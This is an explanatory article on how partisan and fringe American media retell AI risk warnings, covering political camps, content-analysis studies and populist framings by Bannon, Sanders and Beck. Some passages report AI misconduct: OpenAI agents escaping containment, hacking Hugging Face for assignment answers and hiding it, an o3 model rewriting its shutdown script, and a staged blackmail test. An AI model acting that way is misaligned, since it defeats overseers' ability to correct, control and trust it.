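# How Partisan and Fringe Media Adopt AI Risk Narratives, and What Follows

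## What an AI risk narrative is, and which media are partisan or fringe

An AI risk narrative is an account of what could go wrong with artificial intelligence (AI), who is to blame and what people should do about it. The best-known one holds that companies are racing to build machines they won't be able to control, and that governments must slow them down. Other narratives concern vanishing jobs, biased software, chatbots that harm children, or a few firms with too much power. Since 2023 these narratives have spread from research papers and online forums to talk shows, party-aligned news sites and conspiracy media, especially in the United States. In retelling them, these outlets often change who is to blame or what should be done.

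The warning that AI could cause human extinction long predates ChatGPT. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces it to the Extropians, a mid-1990s mailing list whose members mostly wanted advanced AI to arrive sooner. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who joined as a teenager, was among the most eager. By 2001 he was trying to work out how to make an AI benevolent, but he never found an answer that satisfied him, and he now wants development to stop. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, made advanced AI an official focus in 2016 and has put more than $530 million into the cause. It is the main funder in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has paid for much AI safety work and is often attacked by critics of that work. (Justen discloses working for a journalism centre that Coefficient Giving funds.) ChatGPT's release in late 2022 brought the warning a mass audience.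 In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic endorsed it.

### The main worries about AI

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The extreme case is existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. It usually involves superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) lays out the usual argument. More capable systems will pursue longer-term goals with less supervision. Those goals may differ from what their makers wanted, because training rewards only a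 rough stand-in for the real aim. Since more resources help with almost any goal, such a system would tend to gather them at people's expense. "Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for people who think AI may cause catastrophe.

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, such as for fraud, hacking or help with a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The report's findings on jobs are more tentative. Economists disagree about how AI will affect employment, and the evidence up to the end of 2025 showed no effect on total employment but some weakening of demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

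Misinformation, censorship and bias are hard to separate, because readers disagree about whether a filter is removing falsehoods or silencing opinions. "Bias" also has two meanings. Researchers use it for software that treats groups of people unequally, and findings in 2016 of racial bias in facial recognition and prison-sentencing tools did much to motivate that research early on. Conservative critics more often mean that chatbots and content moderators lean left.

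Three further worries have become very important in politics. The first is harm to children, which covers fake pornography and suicides after conversations with chatbots. The second is concentrated power, the fear that whoever owns the strongest AI systems will dominate the economy or the state. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* quotes Steve Bannon, a former White House strategist who hosts the talk show *War Room*, calling this "technofeudalism". The third and most local worry is about data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI. Neighbours dislike how they look and fear higher electricity bills.

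### What "AI safety" and "alignment" refer to

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for a broad meaning of "AI safety" that includes any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Every worry above qualifies under that definition. But they find that people in the field rarely apply it, and that many reserve the term for catastrophic risks from future systems, treating bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal. The choice of definition influences who counts as an expert and who gets invited when politicians discuss the subject. The international report narrowed its scope between editions. Its 2025 version covered bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright, but the 2026 version left them out to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems, though it still covered jobs. In American politics, too, an "AI safety advocate" is normally someone who worries chiefly about catastrophe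 from advanced AI, whether through loss of control or misuse.

"Alignment" is narrower still. It means an AI system's tendency to act in line with human intentions, values or norms, but the definition doesn't specify whether these are the developer's, the user's or society's. The concept bears directly on loss of control but on few other risks. An AI that obeys a fraudster is aligned with its user, and an obedient AI could still replace a clerk or strain a power grid. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) similarly treats alignment as an engineering requirement that a system should meet, but says that meeting it does not make the system safe. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) adds that safety researchers often treat alignment as a formal property to verify with tests, a habit that some critics call "safetywashing".

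Outside research, the vocabulary is looser. Kate Gage, who directs the Higher Ground Institute, found in an earlier edition of *The AI Factions*, her running guide to AI politics, that political groups use "safety" to mean different things. Safety advocates mean extinction risk, ethics critics mean bias and discrimination, and Trump's populist supporters mean child protection. Investors who oppose regulation see the word as a disguise for regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules to keep rivals out. Two senators can therefore both demand "AI safety" and want quite different laws.

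### Partisan media, fringe media and how they influence people

Partisan media are outlets and shows that openly or consistently favour one political side, such as the conservative news site The Daily Signal and the socialist magazine *Jacobin*. Fringe media are outlets outside mainstream journalism that regularly publish conspiracy theories or claims that experts and courts have rejected. The standard American example is Infowars, on which Alex Jones called the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting a hoax. The categories overlap. *War Room* openly backs Trump's movement and has also repeatedly aired the false claim that he won the 2020 election.

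Calling an outlet partisan or fringe doesn't establish whether a particular article is accurate. The American Conservative's name makes its leanings clear, but in its survey of the right's dispute over AI, the magazine acknowledges that the sceptics lack a clear positive vision and that their proposals are sometimes vague.

One way media influence opinion is framing. Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)* reproduces the usual definition, by the communication scholar Robert Entman, in which a communicator selects some parts of reality and makes them stand out to promote a particular problem, cause, moral judgement or remedy. If a town raises its parking charges, one newspaper might report a tax on shoppers and another a plan for cleaner air, though both report the price correctly. Reframing is retelling a claim so that its cause, villain or remedy changes while the claimed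 danger stays the same. For example, Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) contrasts a story in which AI calls for a worldwide slowdown with one in which America must beat China to it. Both stories treat AI as enormously powerful, but they lead to opposite laws. According to the piece, many prominent people in the debate want to believe both.

Agenda setting concerns which issues people think about. If the local television news opens with a burglary every night, viewers will name crime as the town's main problem, even in a year when burglaries fall. They may still disagree about what to do. Researchers use the term "salience" for the amount of attention an issue gets, which is separate from the side the public takes on it.

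Critics of the extinction warning make the agenda-setting argument that talk of doom draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this argument with an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, in which people who read existential-risk narratives became more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about current harms. That result counts against the simplest version of the argument, in which one fear crowds out another in a reader's mind. It leaves open whether newsrooms, funders and legislatures, which have limited time and money, respond the same way.

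A party cue is a signal from a party or its leaders that tells supporters which position belongs to their side. For example, a voter who has never thought about a water bond may vote as their party's leaflet recommends. But in an experiment summarised in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), people moved toward their own party's stance only when the researchers presented the parties as polarized on the issue. The same paper describes work by Bolsen and Druckman on politicization, the process by which a question of fact or policy becomes a contest between parties. They studied attitudes to fracking and carbon nanotubes, a material that few people have strong feelings about. Scientific information could raise support for the technologies and politicized information could lower it, but warnings and corrections raised it again. If AI resembles these cases, a party's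 stance on it may sway few voters until the parties visibly divide, and early politicization may be reversible.

### Three things called polarization

Commentators say that AI "is polarizing" or "isn't polarized yet" without specifying which of three things they mean.

Polarization can mean a gap in opinion, measured on a survey question as the partisan gap, or the difference between Republicans' and Democrats' answers. It can also mean that supporters of each party dislike the other side, whatever they think about policy, which political scientists call affective polarization. A literature review from the Carnegie Endowment (2023) describes how research moved from policy differences among politicians to this dislike among ordinary people, though an essay from the Hoover Institution argues that scholars took up the idea too quickly and left major questions unexamined. A third meaning is conflict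 among leaders that voters do not share.

The distinction matters for data centres because a reader who followed only the quarrel between political leaders would badly misjudge the voters. In the figures that Gage cites, three-quarters of Democrats and nearly two-thirds of Republicans oppose having a data centre nearby, a gap of roughly ten points. Yet when New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a pause on new data centres, a White House official told Axios, in *AI scrambles the political map* (2026), that Democrats "want to stifle innovation" and weaken America against China.

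Leaders and the public can also differ in ways that have little to do with party. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey study in several countries, found strong support for regulation and a general preference for safety over innovation. Elite respondents, however, were less likely to put safety first.

### The political camps

In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) counts six camps in American AI politics. The table lists these camps, with details from Gage, Justen and The American Conservative. MAGA stands for "Make America Great Again", Trump's slogan.

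| Camp | Examples | What it wants | Whom or what it blames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech right: investors, founders and commentators allied with the Republican Party | Marc Andreessen, David Sacks | Fast development, light regulation and preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject | Regulators and "doomers", who it thinks hand the lead to China |
| MAGA populists: Trump supporters who distrust large technology companies | Steve Bannon, Senator Josh Hawley | Restraints on AI that protect workers, children and communities | Big Tech and its friends in the White House |
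| AI safety advocates | Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Center for AI Safety | Binding rules for leading AI companies; for some, a halt | Companies that race ahead without knowing how to control their systems |
| AI ethics critics | Timnit Gebru, the AI Now Institute | Action on present harms, and the freedom to refuse harmful systems | Companies that profit from bias, surveillance and cheap labour |
| Left-wing AI populists | Guardrails Alliance, Tomorrow Together | Limits on tech wealth and power, often including a pause on data centres | Tech oligarchs and politicians who take their money |
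| Pragmatists | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor | Workable rules for AI as a powerful but normal technology | Exaggeration, both utopian and apocalyptic |

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares a manifesto-style text from each of three groups and shows that they disagree about far more than the odds of disaster. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, presents all of humanity as the potential loser and wants an international "off switch". Andreessen's manifesto presents stagnation as the enemy and entrepreneurs as the heroes. The Distributed AI Research Institute, an ethics group, wants technology that serves marginalised communities. One text per group is a small sample, and Andreessen speaks for no organisation.

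Other observers divide the camps differently. Justen counts the ethics critics as part of a broader anti-AI left and denies that the pragmatists are a camp, since nobody holds conferences or lobbies on their behalf. The American Conservative divides the right into sceptics, techno-optimists and a large, loosely committed middle that includes most elected Republicans. That middle is easy to overlook because its members say little publicly, but it holds most of the Republican votes in Congress.

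### From a warning to a law

A warning has to go through several steps before it can affect legislation. First, a researcher, company or campaign group issues it. A carrier, such as a talk-show host or columnist, then retells it for a particular audience. Some people in that audience change their minds, or start to care about something they already believed. Groups that share a worry then form an alliance, perhaps with people they otherwise detest, and press legislators to pass or block a law.

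A January 2026 broadcast shows the early steps. Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell, the Daily Signal's White House correspondent, told Steve Bannon's audience that three coalitions had united against Andreessen's "tech accelerationists". According to *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon* (Perrotta, 2026), one coalition wanted to protect jobs, one feared Chinese influence and one worried about children. Extinction does not appear in the account. Mitchell also anticipated the later steps, expecting that people about to lose their jobs to AI would demand action from Congress.

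The sequence can fail at any point. Humans First, a conservative group whose chair is a veteran of the Tea Party movement, has protested against data centres alongside liberals with anti-Trump signs. Conservative outlets have disavowed it, and a source familiar with the administration told Axios that nobody in the group has any influence in the White House. The group has an audience and allies but seems to have no route to federal law. Politicians can also influence partisan outlets. Candidates look for warnings that voters already respond to, and once a politician has adopted one, partisan outlets have a new reason to repeat it.

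## How left-leaning and right-leaning news outlets differ in covering AI risks

Since at least 2018, researchers have used content analysis, the systematic coding or counting of what texts contain, to compare AI coverage in left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. Studies from before ChatGPT generally found left-leaning outlets more wary of AI. Later American studies, however, found that both sides report plenty of harm but often disagree about who the victims are.

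### Before ChatGPT

In the best-known early study, *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Virginia Tech business-school researchers Yi, Goenka and Pandelaere compared 7,840 articles from liberal-leaning and conservative-leaning outlets. The articles had to mention "algorithm" or "artificial intelligence" and date from 25 May 2019 to 25 May 2021, according to PsyPost's *Liberal media outlets display a higher aversion to artificial intelligence* (2023). The researchers classified outlets using ratings from AllSides, a company that rates the perceived political bias of online news. The New York Times and The Washington Post were classified as liberal, and The Wall Street Journal and the New York Post as conservative. Because the ratings apply to whole outlets, every Wall Street Journal article counted as conservative, whoever wrote it.

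A program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) then scored each article's emotional tone. According to Virginia Tech's *How certain media talk about AI*, the program subtracts the percentage of negative emotion words from the percentage of positive ones and converts the result to a scale from 0 to 100, where higher scores are more positive.

Liberal-leaning outlets scored as more negative. They also showed more concern that AI magnifies racial, gender and income disparities, and the researchers used a mediation analysis to find that this concern helped account for the difference in tone. A mediation analysis tests whether a third factor can statistically account for a difference between two groups. The explanation is plausible, but this kind of analysis of published articles can't rule out that something else, such as the choice of stories, produced both the concern and the tone.

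Tone also became more negative after a police officer murdered George Floyd on 25 May 2020, the midpoint of the sample. Yi and colleagues attribute this to greater attention to social bias. But OpenAI released GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, three days later. In a University of Vienna master's thesis, *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, Paluch (2026) found that tone declined in those same weeks in a different collection of articles, and linked the decline to GPT-3. The two studies may have measured the same drop, and neither can separate the effects of Floyd's murder, GPT-3's release, and the first months of the pandemic.

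*An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 Reuters Institute factsheet by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, found a similar divide in the choice of topics across eight months of reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones stressed ethics and discrimination. The larger finding was that all of them depended heavily on companies. Most articles started from an industry concern, and industry supplied more sources than any other group. Outlets often repeated companies' self-interested claims about what AI could do and gave little space to how governments might respond.

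American coverage of facial recognition was similar. *Recognize the bias?* (2024) analysed 451 articles from 23 outlets. Left-leaning outlets focused on ethical problems, while right-leaning ones wrote more about foreign governments abusing the technology and about its usefulness to police. AI companies were again the main source of information. Coverage from either side could leave readers worried about surveillance, but readers of right-leaning outlets would more often worry about its use abroad.

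### Which harms each side reports

In South Korea, the divide was visible in the first months after ChatGPT's release. Dolan (2025), in *Media coverage of artificial intelligence split along political lines, study finds*, describes a 2024 study by Mikyung Chang of Korea University. Chang examined 584 articles published between 30 November 2022 and 30 June 2023 in the conservative *Chosun Ilbo* and the progressive *Hankyoreh*. Two trained coders sorted them by whether they presented AI as "development" or "crisis". The conservative paper mostly presented AI as development, in stories about growth and competitiveness, while the progressive paper was more likely to present it as a crisis, in stories about privacy, lost jobs and fake news. Because the study covered only one newspaper on each side, the difference could reflect the habits of the two newsrooms rather than ideology.

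The most detailed American evidence comes from *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). The researchers collected English-language articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the articles that described effects of AI, summarise each harm in a sentence, and assign it to one of seven categories: discrimination and toxic content, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious actors and misuse, human-computer interaction (such as overreliance on chatbots), socioeconomic and environmental harm, and failures of AI systems themselves. They also labelled 300 harms by hand, and the model's agreement with their labels scored 0.90 on a measure where 1 is perfect.

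The process identified 36,793 harms in 12,385 articles, nearly two-thirds of them American. Socioeconomic and environmental harm received the most coverage in the United States and South Africa, while misuse received the most in the other four countries. The researchers added political ratings for the American outlets only, using Media Bias/Fact Check, a website similar to AllSides. The table gives the share of articles from the furthest-left and furthest-right groups of outlets that reported each kind of harm. One article can count in several rows.

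| Kind of harm | Left outlets | Right outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-leaning outlets cover misuse far more often than any other harm. Left-leaning outlets cover socioeconomic and environmental harm most often, but only by half a percentage point over misuse. Every article in the sample reported at least one harm, so the percentages show which harms an outlet covers when it covers any, not how worried it is overall.

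The second row looks like a reversal of the Virginia Tech result, since right outlets reported discrimination more often than left ones. The wording largely explains it. Right outlets complained that Google's Gemini had portrayed America's founding fathers as people of colour and that ChatGPT might be skewed against conservatives. Left outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and on a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. Coverage of misuse divided in the same way. On the right, the government might misuse AI to "make AI woke" or suppress conservative thought; on the left, the technology might "elevate extremist content" or help conspiracy theorists spread claims of voter fraud. This is reframing in a nearly pure form, with victim and villain exchanged. (GPT-4o summarised the harms instead of copying them out, so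 some of these phrases may be the model's and not the outlets'.)

Within the category for failures of AI systems, right-leaning outlets wrote more about loss of control and the end of humanity, while left-leaning outlets wrote about unreliable products, such as chatbots with guardrails that users can easily break. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), an earlier paper covering 27 countries, found that 9.1% of articles from right-biased outlets mentioned existential risk, against 6.8% from left-biased ones. Environmental harm appeared in 0.7% of articles from right-biased outlets and 2.4% from left-biased ones. This suggests that right-leaning news does not ignore warnings about extinction, though the gap on existential risk is small, the figures pool outlets from very different countries, and the model sorted harms less accurately in this study.

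The American findings may not describe "the right" as a whole, because they depend on a handful of websites. The right group supplied under 6% of the American articles, or roughly 460, and about three-quarters of those came from HotAir, NewsBusters and the Daily Caller. NewsBusters exists to document liberal bias in the media, so its writers would be expected to find liberal bias in chatbots too. A similar problem affects the right-centre group, which covered socioeconomic and environmental harm more than any other, at 40.2%. More than nine in ten of its articles came from *Forbes*, *Fortune* and Fox Business, and business publications have reasons other than conservatism to write about jobs.

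### Tone, belief and changing vocabulary

Paluch's thesis comes closest to updating the Virginia Tech study. It uses AllSides ratings and LIWC scores to analyze 14,752 American articles published by 14 outlets from 2018 to 2024. Tone became more negative at a similar rate in left, centre and right outlets, by about 0.03 standard deviations a year. Over seven years, that is roughly a fifth of a standard deviation, which few readers would notice. Language about the future, which Paluch measured separately, became more hopeful, especially in centrist outlets.

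Trends in the tone of left-leaning and right-leaning coverage diverged briefly when ChatGPT was released. Paluch compared the month before the release with the month after and found that the trend turned more positive in left and centre outlets and more negative in right ones. Two months is a short period, and a change in trend doesn't establish that right-leaning coverage became more negative than left-leaning coverage. But it is a reason not to assume that left-leaning coverage remained the more negative of the two.

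Even a perfectly reliable tone score couldn't show whether an outlet believes a warning, because LIWC counts words without identifying their target. If a columnist who thinks AI is fine writes that a hysterical doomsday cult is peddling ridiculous fears about a harmless technology, the words "hysterical", "doomsday", "ridiculous" and "fears" lower the score. Another columnist might write that a strong treaty offers our best hope of keeping our children safe from superintelligence. That sentence scores well, though its author may expect catastrophe. Sorting articles by type of harm captures more of their content, but an article that mentions extinction to mock the idea could still be classified under extinction.

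Results from before ChatGPT are also weaker evidence because the subject has changed. From 2019 to 2021, an article about an "algorithm" was likely to concern facial recognition, hiring software or social media feeds. Chatbots, superintelligence and data centres now take up much of the debate, and MAGA populists have given conservative audiences their own reasons to distrust AI companies. Allaham and colleagues' samples are newer but end in October 2024, before Trump's return to office and the worst of the fight over data centres. Their low figures for environmental coverage are probably out of date.

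Search terms also become outdated. Paluch collected only articles containing the exact phrase "artificial intelligence", and acknowledges that this could miss later coverage that refers only to ChatGPT or generative AI. The choice of term has since become partly partisan. AllSides' *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that in September Trump told the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Two months later he criticised Fox News and its host Shannon Bream for not adopting the new term, and Bream kept saying "artificial intelligence", according to AllSides' *Disregarding Trump criticism, Fox host refers to 'AI' instead of 'super intelligence'* (2026). If other outlets follow the president, a search for the old phrase will undercount their coverage. A search for "superintelligence" would return both articles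 that use the official name for AI and warnings about machines that nobody can control.

### Television, podcasts and fringe sites

Research published in 2026 has covered the mainstream press more than partisan media. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found that coverage in three leading American dailies was generally cautious, but more positive when only developers or vendors were discussing their own tools. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) analysed 12,924 articles published since 2022 and found a cautionary slant in North American coverage, but it compares that coverage with China, India and the Middle East, not between parties.

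Fox News is the main exception. *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech* (Hansen, 2026) uses discourse analysis, a close study of language and the assumptions behind it, to examine how the network has presented AI risk since ChatGPT's release. Hansen calls this coverage "red-techno scares", a phrase that recalls America's anticommunist panics. The study can show how Fox presents AI risk, but not how distinctive that presentation is, because it doesn't include a left-leaning outlet for comparison.

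Media Matters, a progressive group that monitors conservative media, reported in October 2026 that Fox News's favourable coverage of data centres rose by 420% after a Republican memo warned about the issue's effect on the midterms. It also reported, in *Fox Business is framing local data center opposition as a threat*, that Fox News's sister channel acknowledges complaints about electricity bills and water but increasingly presents opponents as hostile to growth or aligned with China. Media Matters campaigns against the outlets it studies, which is a reason for caution about what it chooses to count. But it also reports evidence that complicates its case, such as a review that found some right-wing media personalities blaming China for the protests and others conceding that much of the opposition was grassroots.

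Television coverage can be studied more broadly. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) used language models to score more than 400,000 news episodes from six American stations between 2013 and 2025. They found that MSNBC and CNN attacked Republicans more than they promoted Democratic positions, whereas Fox News reinforced Republican views more than it attacked Democratic ones. Nobody has yet published a comparable study of AI coverage. One would be useful because 34% of American adults in the survey that Dutta and colleagues cite prefer television for news, compared with 14% for social media and 6% for podcasts.

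Podcasts matter more than that last figure suggests, because people hear politics on shows that they may not think of as news. Americans now spend more time listening to podcasts than to talk radio, according to Edison Research data reported in Pew Research Center's *Study shows Americans now listen to podcasts more than talk radio* (2026). Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) studied disagreements about AI risk in podcast transcripts in *Why They Disagree*, but all the transcripts came from the technology interviewer Lex Fridman, whose guests include both safety researchers and AI entrepreneurs. *The Cross-Partisan Voices of Podcasts and Their Social Media Ties*, which wasn't about AI, tracked about 5,000 people across popular political podcasts, so sampling shows by political leaning is feasible.

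No content analysis has examined how fringe media cover AI. The 27-country study uses the word "fringe", but for ordinary left-biased and right-biased outlets. It excluded every site that Media Bias/Fact Check classed as conspiracy, pseudoscience or questionable, which makes sense for a study of news. As a result, nobody can say how often Infowars or its competitors discuss AI, or whether extinction comes up more there than in the *New York Post*. The evidence on such outlets consists of individual broadcasts and articles, which can show that someone made a claim but not how common it is.

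## How populist media on the right and left turn the warnings into a case against elites

Populism is a style of politics that sets ordinary people against a corrupt elite. American populists on the right and the left now talk about AI this way. Winsor reports in *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’* (2026) that the liberal columnist Ezra Klein calls this "AI populism", the view that AI is "an elite political project to be resisted".

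The warning that developers may lose control of AI systems more capable than people doesn't fit easily with populism, because it describes an unsolved technical problem that would remain even if kinder or less wealthy people ran the companies. A populist retelling has to add someone to blame, and that choice influences which remedy seems sensible.

### The original warning and two retellings

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, gave the warning one of its largest audiences when he publicly resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to PBS News Hour, he no longer wanted to help develop AI that could advance beyond human control, and his post drew more than 70 million views. In a Fox News interview quoted by The Daily Wire, Coxon warned that self-improving AI might be able to take over the world before 2030 unless development slowed. He wanted countries to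 cooperate instead of racing.

Steve Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders start from the same danger as Coxon, but neither was paraphrasing Coxon, since both had been telling their own versions of the story for months by then.

| | Coxon | Bannon | Sanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Self-improving AI could take over if development continues at speed | A technology that nobody can undo once it is built | AI that escapes human control, after it has taken jobs and isolated children |
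| Who is to blame | Companies that understand the risk and press on | "Tech bros" who want to run the country | Billionaires seeking more wealth and power |
| Remedy | International cooperation to slow down | State laws left in force, and action by Trump | A halt to new data centres and, later, a ban on superintelligence |

### Steve Bannon on *War Room*

Bannon repeats the warnings that the danger from AI is vast and irreversible. He called AI "the central issue of our time" and said, "You can't unwind this," in Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion*, an interview with the technology writer Jon Stokes. On his podcast he called it "the most dangerous technology in the history of mankind", according to AlterNet's *Trump's former chief strategist now warns*, which relayed an ABC News report.

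Bannon also uses AI developers' own words as evidence against them. Salon (2025) quotes him telling listeners to pay attention to the "four horsemen of the apocalypse", among them Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, because they were describing a "Big Bang" in AI. The phrase "summoning the demon", which Bannon repeated to Stokes, comes from a 2014 interview with Musk.

The populist version leaves out the explanation of why control might fail, which is that training can leave a system with goals its makers didn't intend. Bannon instead asked Stokes, "Who controls the country?" His answer was that the tech bros did. The word "control" is still used, but it now refers to a struggle between groups of people, which a *War Room* audience already knows how to follow.

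Bannon calls the technology billionaires "broligarchs". In a broadcast of 6 November 2025, transcribed in Media Matters' *Steve Bannon mocks AI tech sector* (2025), he complained of a "new aristocracy" of "boy geniuses" who were incompetent at everything outside a narrow area of technology. He also accuses them of "techno-feudalism". Livingston, in *Bannon Talks Techno-Feudalism*, traces the term to a book by Yanis Varoufakis, a left-wing Greek economist who argues that the owners of digital platforms collect rents much as feudal lords did. Livingston infers that Bannon borrowed this attack on Silicon Valley from the left because he shares Varoufakis's vocabulary, which he was already using in an interview published in July 2024.

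Populist media also blame AI companies for many harms beyond those in the researchers' warning. Fortune (2026) describes *War Room* running "episode after episode" against AI companies over copyright theft and the destruction of jobs. These complaints give viewers who find extinction far-fetched a reason to be angry too.

Of the remedies Bannon supports, he has had the most success with blocking preemption. He and his allies call preemption "AI amnesty", using a word that conservative audiences know from arguments about illegal immigration. The phrase makes a dispute over which level of government should write the rules sound like a pardon for criminals. Nguyen describes the 2025 campaign in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. Bannon was preparing for a third marathon day of covering a Senate budget bill when Mike Davis, a lawyer close to Trump, called at 8am. Davis wanted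 him to spend the first hour of the show attacking a ban on state AI laws buried in the bill.

Preserving state AI laws does little in itself to stop developers from losing control of AI, since many of those laws concern other harms. But California has a law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, as Cappelletti notes in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and a broad federal ban on state AI laws could have overridden laws like it.

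Bannon's preference for presidential action is harder to reconcile with the danger he describes. At a Washington conference on 15 September 2026, he argued that legislation would take too long and that Trump should act himself. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that Trump had rejected new federal guardrails the day before.

### Bernie Sanders and the progressive outlets

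In *Artificial Intelligence*, a Senate speech of 25 February, Sanders (2026) kept more of the technical warning. He credited it to Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning pioneer of the field, and kept Hinton's hedge that there was "a real chance" of people losing control. He supported the warning by saying that the people who build AI admit they don't fully understand how it makes decisions.

That reason is accurate but incomplete. A developer might not understand a system that works perfectly well, so Sanders also needed to explain why the system would act against people's wishes. He said only that AI can already lie, cheat and blackmail, and did not mention that the best-known blackmail case came from a staged test by Anthropic. He also described an octillion calculations (1 followed by 27 zeros) as an "amount of data", when the figure measures the computing done in training, but this mistake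 does not affect his conclusion.

Most of the speech was about work and wealth. Sanders first asked who was pushing the technology, and named Musk, Jeff Bezos, Larry Ellison, Mark Zuckerberg and Peter Thiel. He said they wanted to become even richer and more powerful. He then cited the industry's own forecasts of what workers could expect, including a prediction by Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman that AI would automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months.

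Citing AI executives is awkward for someone who distrusts them. Stokes points out that Altman and Amodei have a financial reason to predict mass replacement of workers, because it helps persuade investors that the market for AI is as large as the market for labour. Sanders acknowledged that they might be exaggerating but thought Congress should listen anyway. His own evidence varied greatly in strength. A Stanford study had measured a 16% relative decline in employment among young workers in exposed jobs. A report from his committee projected that AI and robotics could replace nearly 100 million American jobs over a decade, a far larger effect than anything yet visible in employment data.

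In *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, an opinion article from his office, Sen. Bernie Sanders compares the AI industry's promises with what corporate America told workers about free trade in the 1990s. The comparison gives his supporters a reason, unrelated to how AI works, to distrust the companies. His *Wall Street Journal* article, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, turns to extinction after jobs, loneliness, privacy, democracy and electricity bills. Even its subtitle presents extinction as uncertain, saying that AI kills "maybe the human race".

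His remedy has moved closer to the original warning. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt new AI data centres until national safeguards were in place. *If you don't think AI can wipe out humanity* (Obeidallah, 2026) reports that in August he wrote to the heads of three AI companies, telling them to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". In September he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill aimed at superintelligence itself.

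Cappelletti reports that the September bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence writes safety rules. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The second part of the definition closely matches what researchers fear, but the first is vaguer, since AI already exceeds people at some mental tasks.

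The description of the danger became less cautious as the remedy became more precise. In Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders says company leaders already admit they "are losing control". He could point to a real incident in July, when more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing. This was a serious containment failure, but not the lasting loss of control that researchers fear. Two weeks later, at the same conference as Bannon, Sanders said that AI "will escape human control" if it surpasses human intelligence. Hinton had warned of a "real chance", but Sanders presented the outcome as certain if that condition was met.

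Progressive outlets and politicians differ in how much of the warning they repeat. Dean Obeidallah, a progressive commentator, repeated it almost in full, contrasting Sanders's letter with a manifesto Zuckerberg published the same day. Alyssa Cass, a Democratic consultant whom Winsor interviewed, instead accused "AI oligarchs" of wanting to colonise children's brains, raise electricity bills and eliminate jobs, none of which requires AI to escape human control.

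Ocasio-Cortez applies the researchers' vocabulary to different harms. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), published by Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, quotes her referring to the "existential harm AI poses to our society" after she lists government surveillance, fake sexual images and inflated electricity bills. These are serious complaints, but none is an existential risk as researchers use the term. A reader could easily conclude that she and Hinton were worried about the same thing.

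### Glenn Beck with and without the technical claim

Glenn Beck, a talk-show host who co-founded Blaze Media, has told the story in both faithful and unrecognisable forms.

The Glenn Beck Program's *Evidence AI is REBELLING against its creators* gave a faithful account of an experiment on OpenAI's o3 model by Palisade Research, an AI safety group. According to the newspaper report Beck read out, Palisade gave the model a series of maths problems, with instructions to shut down appearing after the third. The model rewrote the shutdown script and kept running. Beck also read out Palisade's qualification that such behaviour would matter much more in systems that operate without human oversight.

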